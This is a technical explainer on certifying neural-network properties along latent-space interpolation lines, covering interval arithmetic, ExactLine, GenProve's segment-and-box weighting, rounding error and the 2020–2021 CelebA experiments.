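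The number of parts a real decoder would need depends on how much interval arithmetic widens the range of values at each layer. The CelebA decoder and detector have eight affine layers between them. If each layer made the range three times too wide, the final range would be 3⁸, or 6,561, times too wide, and it would take about 6,561 parts to bring it down to the score's true variation over the whole line. A graphics processor could probably handle that many boxes. If the factor were ten per layer, the number would be 100 million, which is hardly practical for one pair of photographs. These factors are only illustrative, and the real one depends on the trained weights. Zonotopes should need fewer parts than boxes, but each part takes more computation.

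The 2020 comparisons don't settle this, because they apparently didn't test convex methods that split the line. Mirman and colleagues mention covering a set with several boxes as a general technique, but they describe no baseline that used it. Their zonotope methods used one set for the entire line and ignored how probability was distributed along it. Mirman and colleagues point out that such an analysis can only prove properties with a lower limit of 0 or an upper limit of 1. It couldn't show, for example, that between 60% and 80% of a line passes, however precise its sets were.

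This restriction can't explain the whole failure, because a sufficiently precise zonotope could have proved any attribute that held along an entire line, and presumably many of the 100 pairs had one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one zonotope around a whole latent segment is too coarse for networks of this kind. They don't show that every use of convex relaxations fails on decoded images, or that ApproxLine is faster than a zonotope method that is allowed to cut the line into a few hundred parts.

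A fairer test would run each convex method with and without splitting, and give all of them the same amount of time. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) does roughly this for small latent regions. Its comparison includes linear bounds with and without branch-and-bound, with 20 minutes per attempt.

Convex sets can still be useful for certifying other properties of decoders. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, use zonotopes to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input. They report that the method scales to the decoders of VAEs (variational autoencoders) and to a type of GAN. A loose Lipschitz bound is still informative, but a bound on a detector's score proves nothing if it is so loose that it falls below zero.

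With a Lipschitz bound for the decoder and detector together, a grid of samples would be enough to prove the property, much as DeepG's slope bound covers the angles between its samples. If the score can change by at most K per unit of a, and we sample the midpoint of each of n equal parts, the proof requires every sampled score to exceed K/(2n). In the two-pixel example, each absolute value has a slope of at most 2, so K = 4 is a safe choice. Every sample scores 0.5, so five samples are enough, the same number as with boxes.

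Splitting the interpolation into equal parts is simple but wasteful, since it also cuts stretches where no neuron changes sign. A verifier can instead compute where each neuron's input crosses zero and cut only there, so it needs no relaxation.

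## Can every image on the line be computed exactly?

Every image on the line can be computed exactly, apart from rounding errors, if the network consists of affine and ReLU layers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presented ExactLine, an algorithm that cuts a line segment wherever a neuron switches on or off. The network is affine between neighbouring cuts, so a finite list of points describes every image on the line. However, the list can be very long, and in 2020 it often didn't fit into a GPU's memory.

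### Following the segment through the layers

ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time and keeps an ordered list of points, which at first contains only the two endpoints of the latent segment. For each point, it stores the position a on the segment and the activations computed there so far.

An affine layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so ExactLine only has to apply the layer to the stored points, with no cuts.

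At a ReLU layer, take two neighbouring points whose activations are the vectors Q and R. A fraction t of the way from Q to R, the input to neuron i is Q_i + t(R_i − Q_i). This is an affine function of t, so it changes sign at most once, at

t = −Q_i / (R_i − Q_i).

If this value lies between 0 and 1, ExactLine adds a point there. It repeats this for every neuron, sorts the new points and applies the ReLU to all of them. It then treats each shorter segment separately at the next layer.

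ExactLine also has to find where a new point lies on the original latent segment. Affine functions preserve ratios along a line, so a cut 30% of the way from Q to R is also 30% of the way between their positions in latent space. If Q and R are equal, for example because every neuron is off along the whole stretch, no neuron can change sign there and the stretch stays in one piece.

The result is exact because no step adds points that the decoder doesn't produce. Between two neighbouring cuts, no neuron switches, so every layer is affine, and therefore the whole network is too. The decoded line is then a chain of straight segments in pixel space, and ExactLine lists its corners. The average of the two endpoint images, which was a major problem for the convex methods, is included only if the decoder produces it.

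An affine score is lowest at one of the two ends of a piece, so checking the score at every point in the list is enough to decide whether the detector finds an attribute on the entire line. If all the scores are positive, the property is proved, and otherwise the list contains a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete in real-number arithmetic.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ExactLine on a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They varied the distance to an oncoming aircraft and found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn, though it advised a weak left turn on either side. A plot made from evenly spaced samples missed this stretch.

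### An example with two breakpoints

Suppose a small network has one neuron in each of two ReLU layers:

h = ReLU(2a − 1), g = ReLU(0.5 − h), score = g − 0.25.

The input to the first neuron rises from −1 at a = 0 to 1 at a = 1. The formula gives t = 1/2, so ExactLine cuts the line at a = 0.5. The neuron is off when a < 0.5 and on when a > 0.5.

The second neuron's input is 0.5 − h. On the left piece, h is 0, so the input stays at 0.5 and the piece needs no cut. On the right piece, h rises from 0 to 1, so the input falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and crosses zero halfway along the piece, at a = 0.75.

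| Part of the line | h | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2a − 1 | 1.5 − 2a | 1.25 − 2a |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2a − 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The score is positive on the whole first piece and negative on the whole last one. On the middle piece it falls from 0.25 to −0.25 and reaches zero at a = 0.625. The attribute is therefore present on exactly 62.5% of the line. A verifier has to calculate the point at 0.625 to get this share right, even though it isn't a breakpoint of the network, since no neuron switches there.

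### How many pieces can there be?

In the example each ReLU layer added one cut, but larger networks can have far more. Suppose there are L ReLU layers of N neurons each. In the first layer, each neuron's input crosses zero at most once along the line, so there are at most N cuts and N + 1 pieces. In the second layer, each neuron can cross zero once on every one of those pieces, so each piece can break into N + 1 smaller ones. After L layers, the number of pieces is at most

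(N + 1)^L.

For four layers of 100 neurons, the limit is about 104 million. It grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Doubling the width to 200 neurons makes it about 16 times larger, while doubling the depth to eight layers squares it, giving about 10¹⁶. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that networks with one-dimensional inputs can reach this limit if every layer has at least three neurons.

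This bound is still much lower than the bound of (2^N)^L that Sotoudeh and Thakur cite from earlier work for high-dimensional input sets. A line crosses the boundary of a first-layer neuron at most once, while in a high-dimensional space N boundaries can form up to 2^N regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even counting these regions is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any NP problem. On a line, one can count the pieces of such a network by sorting at most N numbers.

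### How many pieces are there in practice?

Measured counts are far below the limit. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of pieces along a line is roughly proportional to the line's length and to the total number of neurons. To reach the limit, each neuron's input would have to cross zero on every piece made by the earlier layers, which means swinging up and down thousands of times. With random weights, the input usually varies much more smoothly, so each neuron cuts the line in only a few places.

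Hanin and Rolnick also counted pieces during training, along lines through the origin and a random training image. They used fully connected networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. Before training, the count was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly at first, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Three layers of 64 neurons would therefore give roughly 200 pieces, compared with a worst case of 274,625.

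Networks with exponentially many pieces exist but seem fragile. Hanin and Rolnick describe a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. When they added a little random noise to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

Convolutional networks also divide lines into a manageable number of pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from a black image to test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Their three networks divided these lines into about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces on average, excluding some outliers. They say ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. If the largest of the three was one of these, it had about one piece for every four units. They also found that classifiers trained to resist pixel noise had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so a robustly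 trained detector may take less computation to verify exactly.

Later work is consistent with this. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the layers, greater depth doesn't give exponentially more pieces on average along a one-dimensional path. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) measured ResNet-18 classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and found that the density of pieces grew steadily with model size. These results come from classifiers or random weights, so a trained decoder may behave differently.

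### Why decoders need more pieces

On a linear piece, every colour value changes at a constant rate, so the decoder can only cross-fade from one image to another. A single cross-fade can show a face slowly getting darker, but not a head turning. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) describes the general case, in which the generator applies one affine map to each region of its latent space.

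If the edge of a cheek moves across 20 columns of pixels, each pixel in its path should keep its old colour until the edge arrives and then change quickly. The columns change one after another, so the decoder needs at least about 20 pieces to draw this edge properly. With a single piece, it would produce the double exposure. Mirman and colleagues therefore expect better decoders to produce more pieces, and suggest thinking of the number of pieces as the model's "generative resolution".

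A classifier needs this less, because its output should ideally stay the same while the head turns. But when it follows a decoder, its input path already has many corners, and it has to process each straight segment separately. The path is also at least as long as the straight line between the two endpoint images. If the number of pieces grows with length, as Hanin and Rolnick proved for random weights, the classifier will divide this path into more pieces than it would the straight line.

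Network size matters too, since the CelebA decoder has three times as many neurons as the detector. Mirman and colleagues don't report how many pieces either network produced, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from size and how much from the images.

### Where the exact method ran out of memory

Mirman and colleagues tested an exact method by running their verifier with all approximation switched off. This should give the same results as ExactLine, up to rounding, but it runs on a GPU. On the 100 pairs of CelebA photographs, the method frequently ran out of the GPU's 12 GB of memory. When it finishes, its interval has essentially no width, but each failure was counted as the interval from 0 to 1, so the average width mostly reflects how often the method failed.

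A rough calculation shows why memory was the bottleneck. The method stores a full set of activations for every point in its list. Judging by the architecture, the decoder's widest layer has 16 channels of 64 × 64 values, or 65,536 neurons. At four bytes per value, each point needs about 0.26 MB, so even an otherwise empty card has room for fewer than 50,000 points. If the decoder produces about one piece for each of its 74,128 neurons, as Hanin and Rolnick's classifiers did, the list would exceed that limit before the detector processed anything.

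The exact method succeeded on all 100 pairs of handwritten digits, which fits this estimate because those networks were probably much smaller. The paper gives two conflicting sizes, and only the one in the appendix, 14,512 neurons for the decoder and 4,804 for the detector, matches the layers listed for images of 28 × 28 pixels. At that size, the two networks together have about a fifth as many neurons as the CelebA networks. The same calculation gives room for more than 200,000 points, and only about 19,000 would be expected.

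Exact verification may still be possible at this size, despite the CelebA failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur had the same problem with very large classifiers, which could need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so in those cases their program splits the line and processes the parts separately. Analysing ten parts one after another would need roughly a tenth of the memory. Mirman and colleagues don't mention trying this for the exact method, and their limit of 60 seconds per pair might have stopped it anyway. Current data-centre GPUs also have more than ten times as much memory as the card they used.

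Hanspal and Lomuscio wrote in 2023 that earlier work had reported that deterministic verification through a useful decoder did not scale beyond small networks. In the same year, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* reported that GCERT computed the exact output of a digit generator on a latent segment in about 0.2 seconds. Complete certification took about one to four seconds for classifiers of three to six layers.

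Exact computation can also take too long, especially with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window of activations. ExactLine can handle these layers by cutting the line wherever a different value becomes the largest. But on networks built for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, each run took Sotoudeh and Thakur more than an hour, mainly because of very large max-pooling layers. ApproxLine and GenProve save memory and time by merging some of the pieces into boxes, so they are not exact on those parts of the line.

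### Sigmoid and tanh outputs

Many decoders end with a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to keep every colour value between 0 and 1, or with tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. Neither function is piecewise linear, so each turns a straight segment into a curve.

For example, suppose the input to a pixel's sigmoid rises from 0 to 4 along one piece, so the pixel's value rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. Halfway along, the true value is σ(2), or about 0.88, but the average of the two end values is about 0.74. Storing the ends is therefore no longer enough, and extra cuts would reduce the error without removing it.

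A sigmoid between the decoder and the detector also complicates the next layer, where each neuron receives a weighted sum of many different sigmoid curves. This sum can cross zero several times, and there is generally no formula for where it does so. A sigmoid at the end of the detector would not cause this problem, because its output is above 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, so the verifier could check the input instead.

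Mirman and colleagues avoided this by giving their decoder a linear output, which doesn't confine the colour values to a fixed range. GCERT instead replaces the sigmoid with two ReLUs:

ReLU(−ReLU(x) + 1).

This function equals 1 when x is negative, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that. It slopes downwards, unlike a sigmoid, but the layer before it can compensate by reversing the signs of its weights. For outputs between −1 and 1, GCERT uses ReLU(−ReLU(x) + 2) − 1. Each colour value can add at most two cuts to each existing piece, one at each end of the function's sloping section.

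Replacing the sigmoid with clipping gives a different decoder, so a certificate for the clipped decoder doesn't apply to images from the original. The clipped decoder must be trained, or at least retrained, and its images must be good enough to use. The GCERT paper reports that the change doesn't affect the generator's capability. It made the change in two of its five generators, a DCGAN for digits and a WGAN for faces of 64 × 64 pixels, but not in larger ones such as StyleGAN. The alternative is to keep the sigmoid and bound it with a relaxation that the verifier refines step by step.

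### Does rounding undermine the claim?

ExactLine is exact for real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision when computed from left to right and rounded down. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives the correct answer, 1.

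Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the network being verified. Sotoudeh and Thakur use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They say it slightly misplaces the cuts but consider this unlikely to matter in practice. This is plausible because a ReLU has no jumps. Between the computed cut and the true one, the neuron's input is close to zero, so treating the neuron as on instead of off hardly changes the output.

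But a small error can still make a proof wrong if the score is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated the robustness claims of a complete verifier and constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. They searched for these failures deliberately. A line between two ordinary photographs is less likely to contain one by chance, but that is not enough for a certificate meant to hold against an adversary.

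The deployed network may also round differently from the one the verifier analysed. According to *TAO* (2025), real-number proofs can certify networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic, and deployed systems can add numbers in different orders. The same detector could therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

How much an error in the score changes the share depends on the score's margin and slope. In the two-breakpoint example, the score falls by 2 per unit of a where it crosses zero, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in the score moves the crossing by 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the share is still 62.5% for practical purposes. If a score stayed at 10⁻⁷ along half the line, the same error could change the share by 50 percentage points.

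Rounding error matters most when the bounds are very narrow. Mirman and colleagues reported bounds less than 3 × 10⁻⁶ wide when they compared decoders. In single precision, PyTorch's default, each operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and some layers of these networks add up thousands of terms. The accumulated error could plausibly be as large as the reported width, in which case the true share might lie just outside the bounds.

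Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations. For a latent segment, the verifier could compute an upper limit δ on the total rounding error in the score and certify only the parts of the line where the computed score exceeds δ. It would then return a narrow interval for the share instead of a single number, but the interval would also hold for the network as it actually runs.

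## How does GenProve bound the share of the line that keeps an attribute?

GenProve follows the latent segment through the decoder and the detector as ExactLine does, but replaces some runs of short linear pieces with boxes. A box takes little memory and never splits, however many neurons change sign inside it. GenProve also records the share of the latent segment that each piece or box represents. At the detector's output, it adds up the shares of the pieces and boxes that certainly keep the attribute to get a lower bound. It then adds the shares of those that might keep it to get an upper bound. Mirman and colleagues published the algorithm in 2020 under the verifier's earlier name, ApproxLine.

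### A list of segments and boxes

At every layer, GenProve stores a list of parts. Each part is either a segment, given by its two endpoints, or a box, given by its centre c and half-widths r. The list starts with one part, the latent segment. At each later layer, the parts together must contain every activation vector that the network can produce there from a point on that segment.

GenProve treats segments exactly as ExactLine does, so this step adds no points that the network doesn't produce.

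Boxes go through interval arithmetic. An affine layer with weights W and constant vector b moves the centre to Wc + b and, as before, changes the half-widths to |W|r. A ReLU layer acts on the two ends of each neuron's range, so the new box has

c′ = (ReLU(c + r) + ReLU(c − r))/2, r′ = (ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c − r))/2.

For instance, a neuron with c = 1 and r = 3 ranges from −2 to 4. After the ReLU it ranges from 0 to 4, so c′ = 2 and r′ = 2. The layer maps each box to a single box, whereas it could break a segment into thousands of pieces.

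Before it applies a layer, GenProve can simplify the list by replacing a segment with its bounding box, the smallest box that contains both endpoints, or by merging several boxes into the smallest box that contains them all. Both operations only add points, so the list still contains everything the network can produce, and the verifier stays sound. If the detector's score is positive on every part of the final list, the attribute holds along the whole line.

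The added points reduce precision because a box lets every neuron vary independently. However, no side of the box can be longer than the run of segments it replaces, so boxing a short run adds only points close to that run. Later layers widen the box, so a box created early reduces precision more than one created late.

### Which pieces does GenProve merge?

Mirman and colleagues simplify the list before each convolutional layer, but only where a chain of connected segments has more than 1,000 points. They merge short segments into boxes. The relaxation percentage p sets which segments are short enough to merge, and the clustering parameter k limits how many go into the same box.

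GenProve starts at one end of a chain of t points and replaces each segment with its bounding box until it reaches the other end, has visited more than t/k points, or reaches a segment longer than the p-th percentile of segment lengths in the chain. It then merges the boxes from this run into one, leaves the next segment as it is, and starts again on the rest of the chain.

For example, with p = 0.02 and k = 100, a chain of 10,001 points has 10,000 segments, and only about the 200 shortest can go into boxes. A run ends after roughly 100 points, so if those 200 segments were all adjacent, they would become about two boxes. If they were scattered, each would get its own box. That saves no memory at first, since a box takes two vectors, just as a segment does, but it prevents those segments from splitting at later layers.

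Replacing a long run of short segments with a single box saves much more memory. In the CelebA decoder's widest layer, each point takes about 0.26 MB, so a chain of 100 segments, which has 101 points, needs about 26 MB. A single box needs about 0.5 MB. The saving is even larger if the segments would have split before that layer.

Setting p = 0 turns merging off and gives the exact method, so k has no effect. At the other extreme, putting the latent segment itself into a box before the first layer would reduce the method to ordinary interval arithmetic, which is fast but usually too imprecise to prove anything.

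Setting p = 1 doesn't reduce the whole line to a single box. In the CelebA decoder, merging begins only at the convolutional layers, so GenProve computes the line exactly through the first two layers, which are fully connected and have 400 and 2,048 neurons. The limit set by k also keeps a long chain from being merged into one box.

At p = 0.02, merging removes at most about 2% of a chain's segments each time, which can't help much if the exact method far exceeds the memory limit. So when the GPU ran out of memory in the 2020 experiments, the program multiplied p by 1.5 and k by 0.95 and started again without resetting the clock. Ten retries raise p from 0.02 to its maximum of 1. A faster schedule, which multiplies p by 3, takes four retries. In both schedules, k never falls below 5.

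This schedule starts with a precise approximation and coarsens it, the reverse of what many verifiers do. Mirman and colleagues chose this order because their runs hit the memory limit only occasionally and the time limit rarely, so the precise first attempt often succeeded. They report the starting values of p and k for each experiment but not the final values, so it is hard to tell how much merging the harder pairs of photographs needed.

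### Giving every part a weight

To bound a share of the line, GenProve gives each part a weight λ that records how much of the line it represents. The latent segment starts with weight 1. An affine layer may stretch or shrink a segment, but its weight stays the same because it still comes from the same part of latent space.

When a ReLU layer cuts a segment, GenProve divides the segment's weight between the pieces in proportion to their lengths. If it cuts a segment of weight 0.2 at 30% of the way along, the pieces get weights of 0.06 and 0.14. This is correct because affine functions preserve ratios along a line. A bounding box gets the weight of the segment it replaces, and a merged box gets the total weight of its members, so the weights always add up to 1.

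A segment's weight is spread evenly along it, but GenProve doesn't know how a box's weight is spread. If a box has weight 0.6, then 60% of the latent segment leads to activations somewhere inside it, and they could all be in one corner. Mirman and colleagues express this by letting the list stand for a set of probability distributions. The set contains every mixture

λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + … + λₙμₙ,

where μ_j is the uniform distribution on part j if that part is a segment, and can be any distribution on part j if it is a box. The true distribution of activations is always one of these mixtures. The technique is called probabilistic abstract interpretation and comes from program analysis. Mirman and colleagues believed theirs was the first application to neural networks.

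Two boxes can overlap without making the result wrong, because a weight measures a share of the latent segment, not how much activation space the box fills. If two boxes of weight 0.3 each cover the same region, at least 60% of the line passes through that region. The algorithm must still count each stretch of the line only once. When a newly merged box contains other parts of the list, the algorithm deletes those parts and adds their weights to the box's. If more than one merged box contains a part, the algorithm assigns it only to the first.

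Equal lengths of the line also don't have to get equal weight. To make the middle count for less, a user could choose a distribution over a that puts less probability there, then weight each piece by the probability of its range of a-values. Mirman and colleagues define the method for any distribution on a segment, but they used only the uniform one in their experiments.

### Deriving the two bounds

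At the detector's output, let q_j be the fraction of part j's stretch of the latent segment on which the detector finds the attribute. The share of the whole line that passes is then

λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + … + λₙqₙ.

GenProve knows all the weights, so it only needs the fractions.

For a segment, the score changes linearly from a value s at one end to s′ at the other, and the fraction follows exactly. If both are positive, q = 1, and if neither is, q = 0. If s is positive and s′ is not, the score reaches zero partway along, and

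q = s/(s − s′).

A box gives only a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest is positive, every point in the box passes and q = 1. If the highest is zero or less, no point passes and q = 0. Otherwise, the score can have either sign, and q could be anything from 0 to 1.

Let e be the sum of λ_j q_j over all segments, A the set of boxes in which every point passes, and B the set of boxes in which at least one point passes. Taking the smallest possible q for each undecided box gives the lower bound, and taking the largest gives the upper one:

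l = e + (total weight of the boxes in A),
u = e + (total weight of the boxes in B).

Every box in A is also in B, so the width u − l is the total weight of the undecided boxes. No narrower bounds would be sound given the final list, because all the weight of an undecided box could lie on a point that passes or on a point that fails. For an attribute absent at the start of the line, consistency lies between 1 − u and 1 − l.

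The final list contains a range for each of the detector's 40 scores, so one run gives bounds for all 40 attributes. A box that is undecided for "bald" may be decided for "young", so the bounds for the two attributes can differ in width.

The network with two breakpoints from the discussion of ExactLine shows why it matters when we create a box. Its exact share was 62.5%. The first ReLU splits the line into two halves. If we put the second half into a box at this point, h can be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the final score between −0.25 and 0.25. The box is undecided and has weight 0.5, and the first half passes, so the bounds on the share are 0.5 and 1.

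Suppose we wait until after the second ReLU and then box only the piece from a = 0.5 to a = 0.75. Its score again ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, but the box has a weight of only 0.25. The last quarter of the line is still a segment and certainly fails, so the bounds are 0.5 and 0.75. Waiting halves the gap between the bounds but requires storing an extra piece in the meantime.

Because the weights add up, one could also analyse equal parts of the line separately and average their bounds, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do when memory is short. Each analysis would then need less merging.

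### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with decoded "images" of two pixels, x1 and x2. The decoded line is a chain of four segments through the points

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2),

with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier applies a ReLU to both pixels and then computes

y1 = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, y2 = x1 − 0.25x2.

It chooses class 1 if y1 is greater than y2. We want to know on what share of the line it does so.

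The second pixel is positive everywhere, so the ReLU changes only the first. On the way from (1, 2) to (−1, 3), x1 crosses zero halfway, at (0, 2.5). It crosses zero again at (0, 4), halfway along the third segment. GenProve cuts both segments there and halves their weights. The ReLU then moves every point with a negative x1 to x1 = 0, which leaves six pieces:

| Piece after the ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|
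| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

The first five pieces are short and close together. GenProve merges them into one box, with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from 2 to 4.5. Its weight is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The list now takes four points instead of seven, two for the box and two for the remaining segment. (The heuristic wouldn't really touch such a short chain, so the merge is only for illustration.)

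In the final layer, y1 is lowest over the box when both pixels are lowest, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. y2 is highest when x1 is largest and x2 is smallest, which gives 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The lowest y1 is greater than the highest y2, so the classifier assigns class 1 to every point in the box.

The remaining segment runs from (y1, y2) = (2.75, −0.125) to (2.75, 3). Only part of it passes, because y2 exceeds y1 at the second end. The lower bound counts only parts that pass completely, so it includes the box's weight but not the segment's, which gives 0.6. The upper bound also includes the segment's weight, because part of the segment passes, which gives 1.

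The first five pieces all pass, so the exact method with all six pieces would give the same lower bound if it also counted only whole pieces. Merging pieces therefore lost no precision.

We can tighten both bounds by computing how much of the segment passes. The margin y1 − y2 falls from 2.875 at one end to −0.25 at the other, so the passing fraction is 2.875/3.125 = 0.92. The segment contributes 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.368, which raises the lower bound to 0.968. The upper bound is also 0.968 because no box is undecided, so the answer is exact even though more than half of the line is in a box.

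A different choice of pieces would have given a much worse result:

| Pieces merged into one box | Points stored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| The first five | 4 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| The last two | 7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All six | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Merging the last two pieces combines a short piece with the longest one. The resulting box contains points on both sides of the classifier's decision boundary, so its weight of 0.5 is undecided, and the merge saves no memory. Merging all six pieces amounts to interval arithmetic on the whole chain and proves nothing. The percentile rule guards against such merges by leaving long segments unmerged. But it depends only on length, so it can still merge a short run of pieces that crosses the boundary.

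### What did the 2020 experiments find?

The main test used the CelebA decoder and detector, which have 98,804 neurons in total. The decoder came from CycleAE, an autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions that was trained for 200 epochs. Mirman and colleagues built CycleAE from CycleGAN, a model that translates images from one style to another, so that the decoder behaves like the generator of a GAN.

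For the 100 pairs of CelebA photographs, each showing the same celebrity twice, ApproxLine started from p = 0.02 and k = 100. Its intervals averaged less than 0.002 wide, and it took under 30 seconds. Random sampling often reached the 60-second limit before its interval was as narrow.

The average width is so small that ApproxLine must have finished on every pair. A failure counted as the interval from 0 to 1, so one failure among 100 pairs would have raised the average width by 0.01, five times the reported maximum. The width is the weight of the undecided boxes, so on average less than 0.2% of a line was in boxes that the detector's score left undecided. The boxes either covered very little of the line or lay almost entirely on one side of the decision boundary.

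One attribute's interval could still be much wider than the average. If 39 of a pair's 40 attributes had exact bounds, the other could have an interval 0.08 wide and the average would still be 0.002. An interval that wide would be too imprecise to decide, for example, whether at least 95% of the line keeps the attribute when the true share is close to 95%.

The four autoencoders in the head-turning comparison were each trained for 20 epochs. Two were VAEs and two were CycleAEs, with 32 or 64 latent dimensions. Mirman and colleagues started from p = 0.02 and k = 200, and used the faster retry schedule. Each analysis took less than 50 seconds, and the fastest took 30.

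The deterministic version of GenProve produced proofs for at least 32 of the 40 attributes, and the CycleAE with 64 dimensions did best. The paper reports that the property was false for every attribute without a proof, so merging lost no proofs in this test. This is stronger evidence of precision than the count of 32, which also depends on how good the decoder and detector are.

The moustache experiment again used the CycleAE with 32 dimensions. Mirman and colleagues proved 30 attributes for the entire line, including "bald" and "young". The bounds for "no beard", 0.83522 and 0.83528, leave only 0.006% of the line in undecided boxes.

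The paper leaves out the moustache attribute because it is supposed to change, so nine of the other 39 attributes also lack a proof. It gives bounds for only one of these nine, "No beard". Bounds for the other eight would be useful, because an attribute that fails on 0.1% of the line calls for a different response from one that fails on half of it.

The head-turning and moustache tests each used a single photograph. The bounds give a lot of information about those two lines but little about how often the same detector would fail on other faces. The test with 100 pairs covers more faces, but the reported result is an average, so it doesn't show which attributes are unreliable.

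### What changed in the 2021 version?

Mirman and colleagues presented the published version in June 2021 at PLDI, a leading programming languages conference. Hägele and Bielik had joined the original three authors. The new version emphasises a wider range of semantic changes, including age and hair colour as well as head turns and moustaches. Mirman and colleagues also say the verifier scales to realistic networks.

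The core of the method seems unchanged. Hanspal and Lomuscio, who built a competing verifier in 2023, describe the 2021 method as approximating line segments with boxes and turning deterministic specifications into probabilistic ones. They present both steps as ways to avoid the poor scaling of deterministic verification.

The 2021 paper reports deterministic proofs for only 23.8% of the queries on ConvMed, a convolutional network with 64,000 activations, which is less impressive than the narrow bounds of 2020. The two results are compatible because a deterministic proof needs every box to pass. A single undecided box with a weight of only 0.0001 prevents the proof but widens the probabilistic bounds by just 0.0001.

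For example, suppose the final list contains 200 boxes and each has a 99% chance of being decided, independently of the others. If the property is true, the chance that all 200 boxes pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. But on average only 1% of the boxes' weight is undecided, so the bounds on the share are at most about 0.01 apart. Neighbouring boxes in a real network are probably not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

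The low rate may have causes other than undecided boxes. Some of the remaining 76.2% of queries may be false, like the attributes without a proof in the head-turning test, and others may have run out of memory or time. We can't tell from the percentage alone how many true properties GenProve missed. The percentage also isn't directly comparable with the 2020 result of 32 out of 40 attributes, which came from one face and a different network.

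When a deterministic proof fails, it is worth using GenProve to bound the share. If the bounds are 0.9999 and 1, at most a ten-thousandth of the line remains in doubt, and one could run the exact method on just that stretch. If they are 0.3 and 0.31, the property is false, and more computation cannot prove it.

GenProve's public code let later researchers build on it. The code released in 2023 with *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* uses GenProve as one of three verification backends for GCERT. Its instructions describe ExactLine and GenProve as almost the same program, and a single setting turns GenProve into ExactLine by disabling the merging.

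The same instructions show that applying the verifier to a new network takes a lot of work. GenProve runs on DiffAI, an earlier verification framework from the same research group, so every operation in a PyTorch model needs a DiffAI counterpart that can handle segments and boxes. Even joining two arrays needs its own class, and the GCERT code modifies several existing components, mostly batch normalisation, to match PyTorch's behaviour. An error in one of these counterparts could make a certificate wrong even though the algorithm is sound, so anyone adapting the code should at least check that the PyTorch and DiffAI versions of the network give the same scores on ordinary images.

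## Does the line change only the intended attribute?

Suppose a verifier proves that a detector finds "young" in every decoded image on the line between a face turned left and the same face turned right. The proof covers only those decoded images. We can conclude that the detector also finds "young" in every real photograph of this person at an angle in between only if we assume that each photograph matches some decoded image, at least closely. None of the line verifiers tests this assumption. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists it as a limitation of its own method, since a specification built from a generative model depends on how well the model captures real-world shifts.

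### How a decoded line can differ from the real change

Hanspal and Lomuscio call a latent set loose if it includes points that decode to images outside the intended change, such as a face that gains a beard while it turns, or that turns further than the second endpoint. They call it incomplete if real images of the change encode to points outside the set. A loose line can make the proof fail even though the detector handles every real head turn correctly. An incomplete line is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed while the detector fails on a real photograph.

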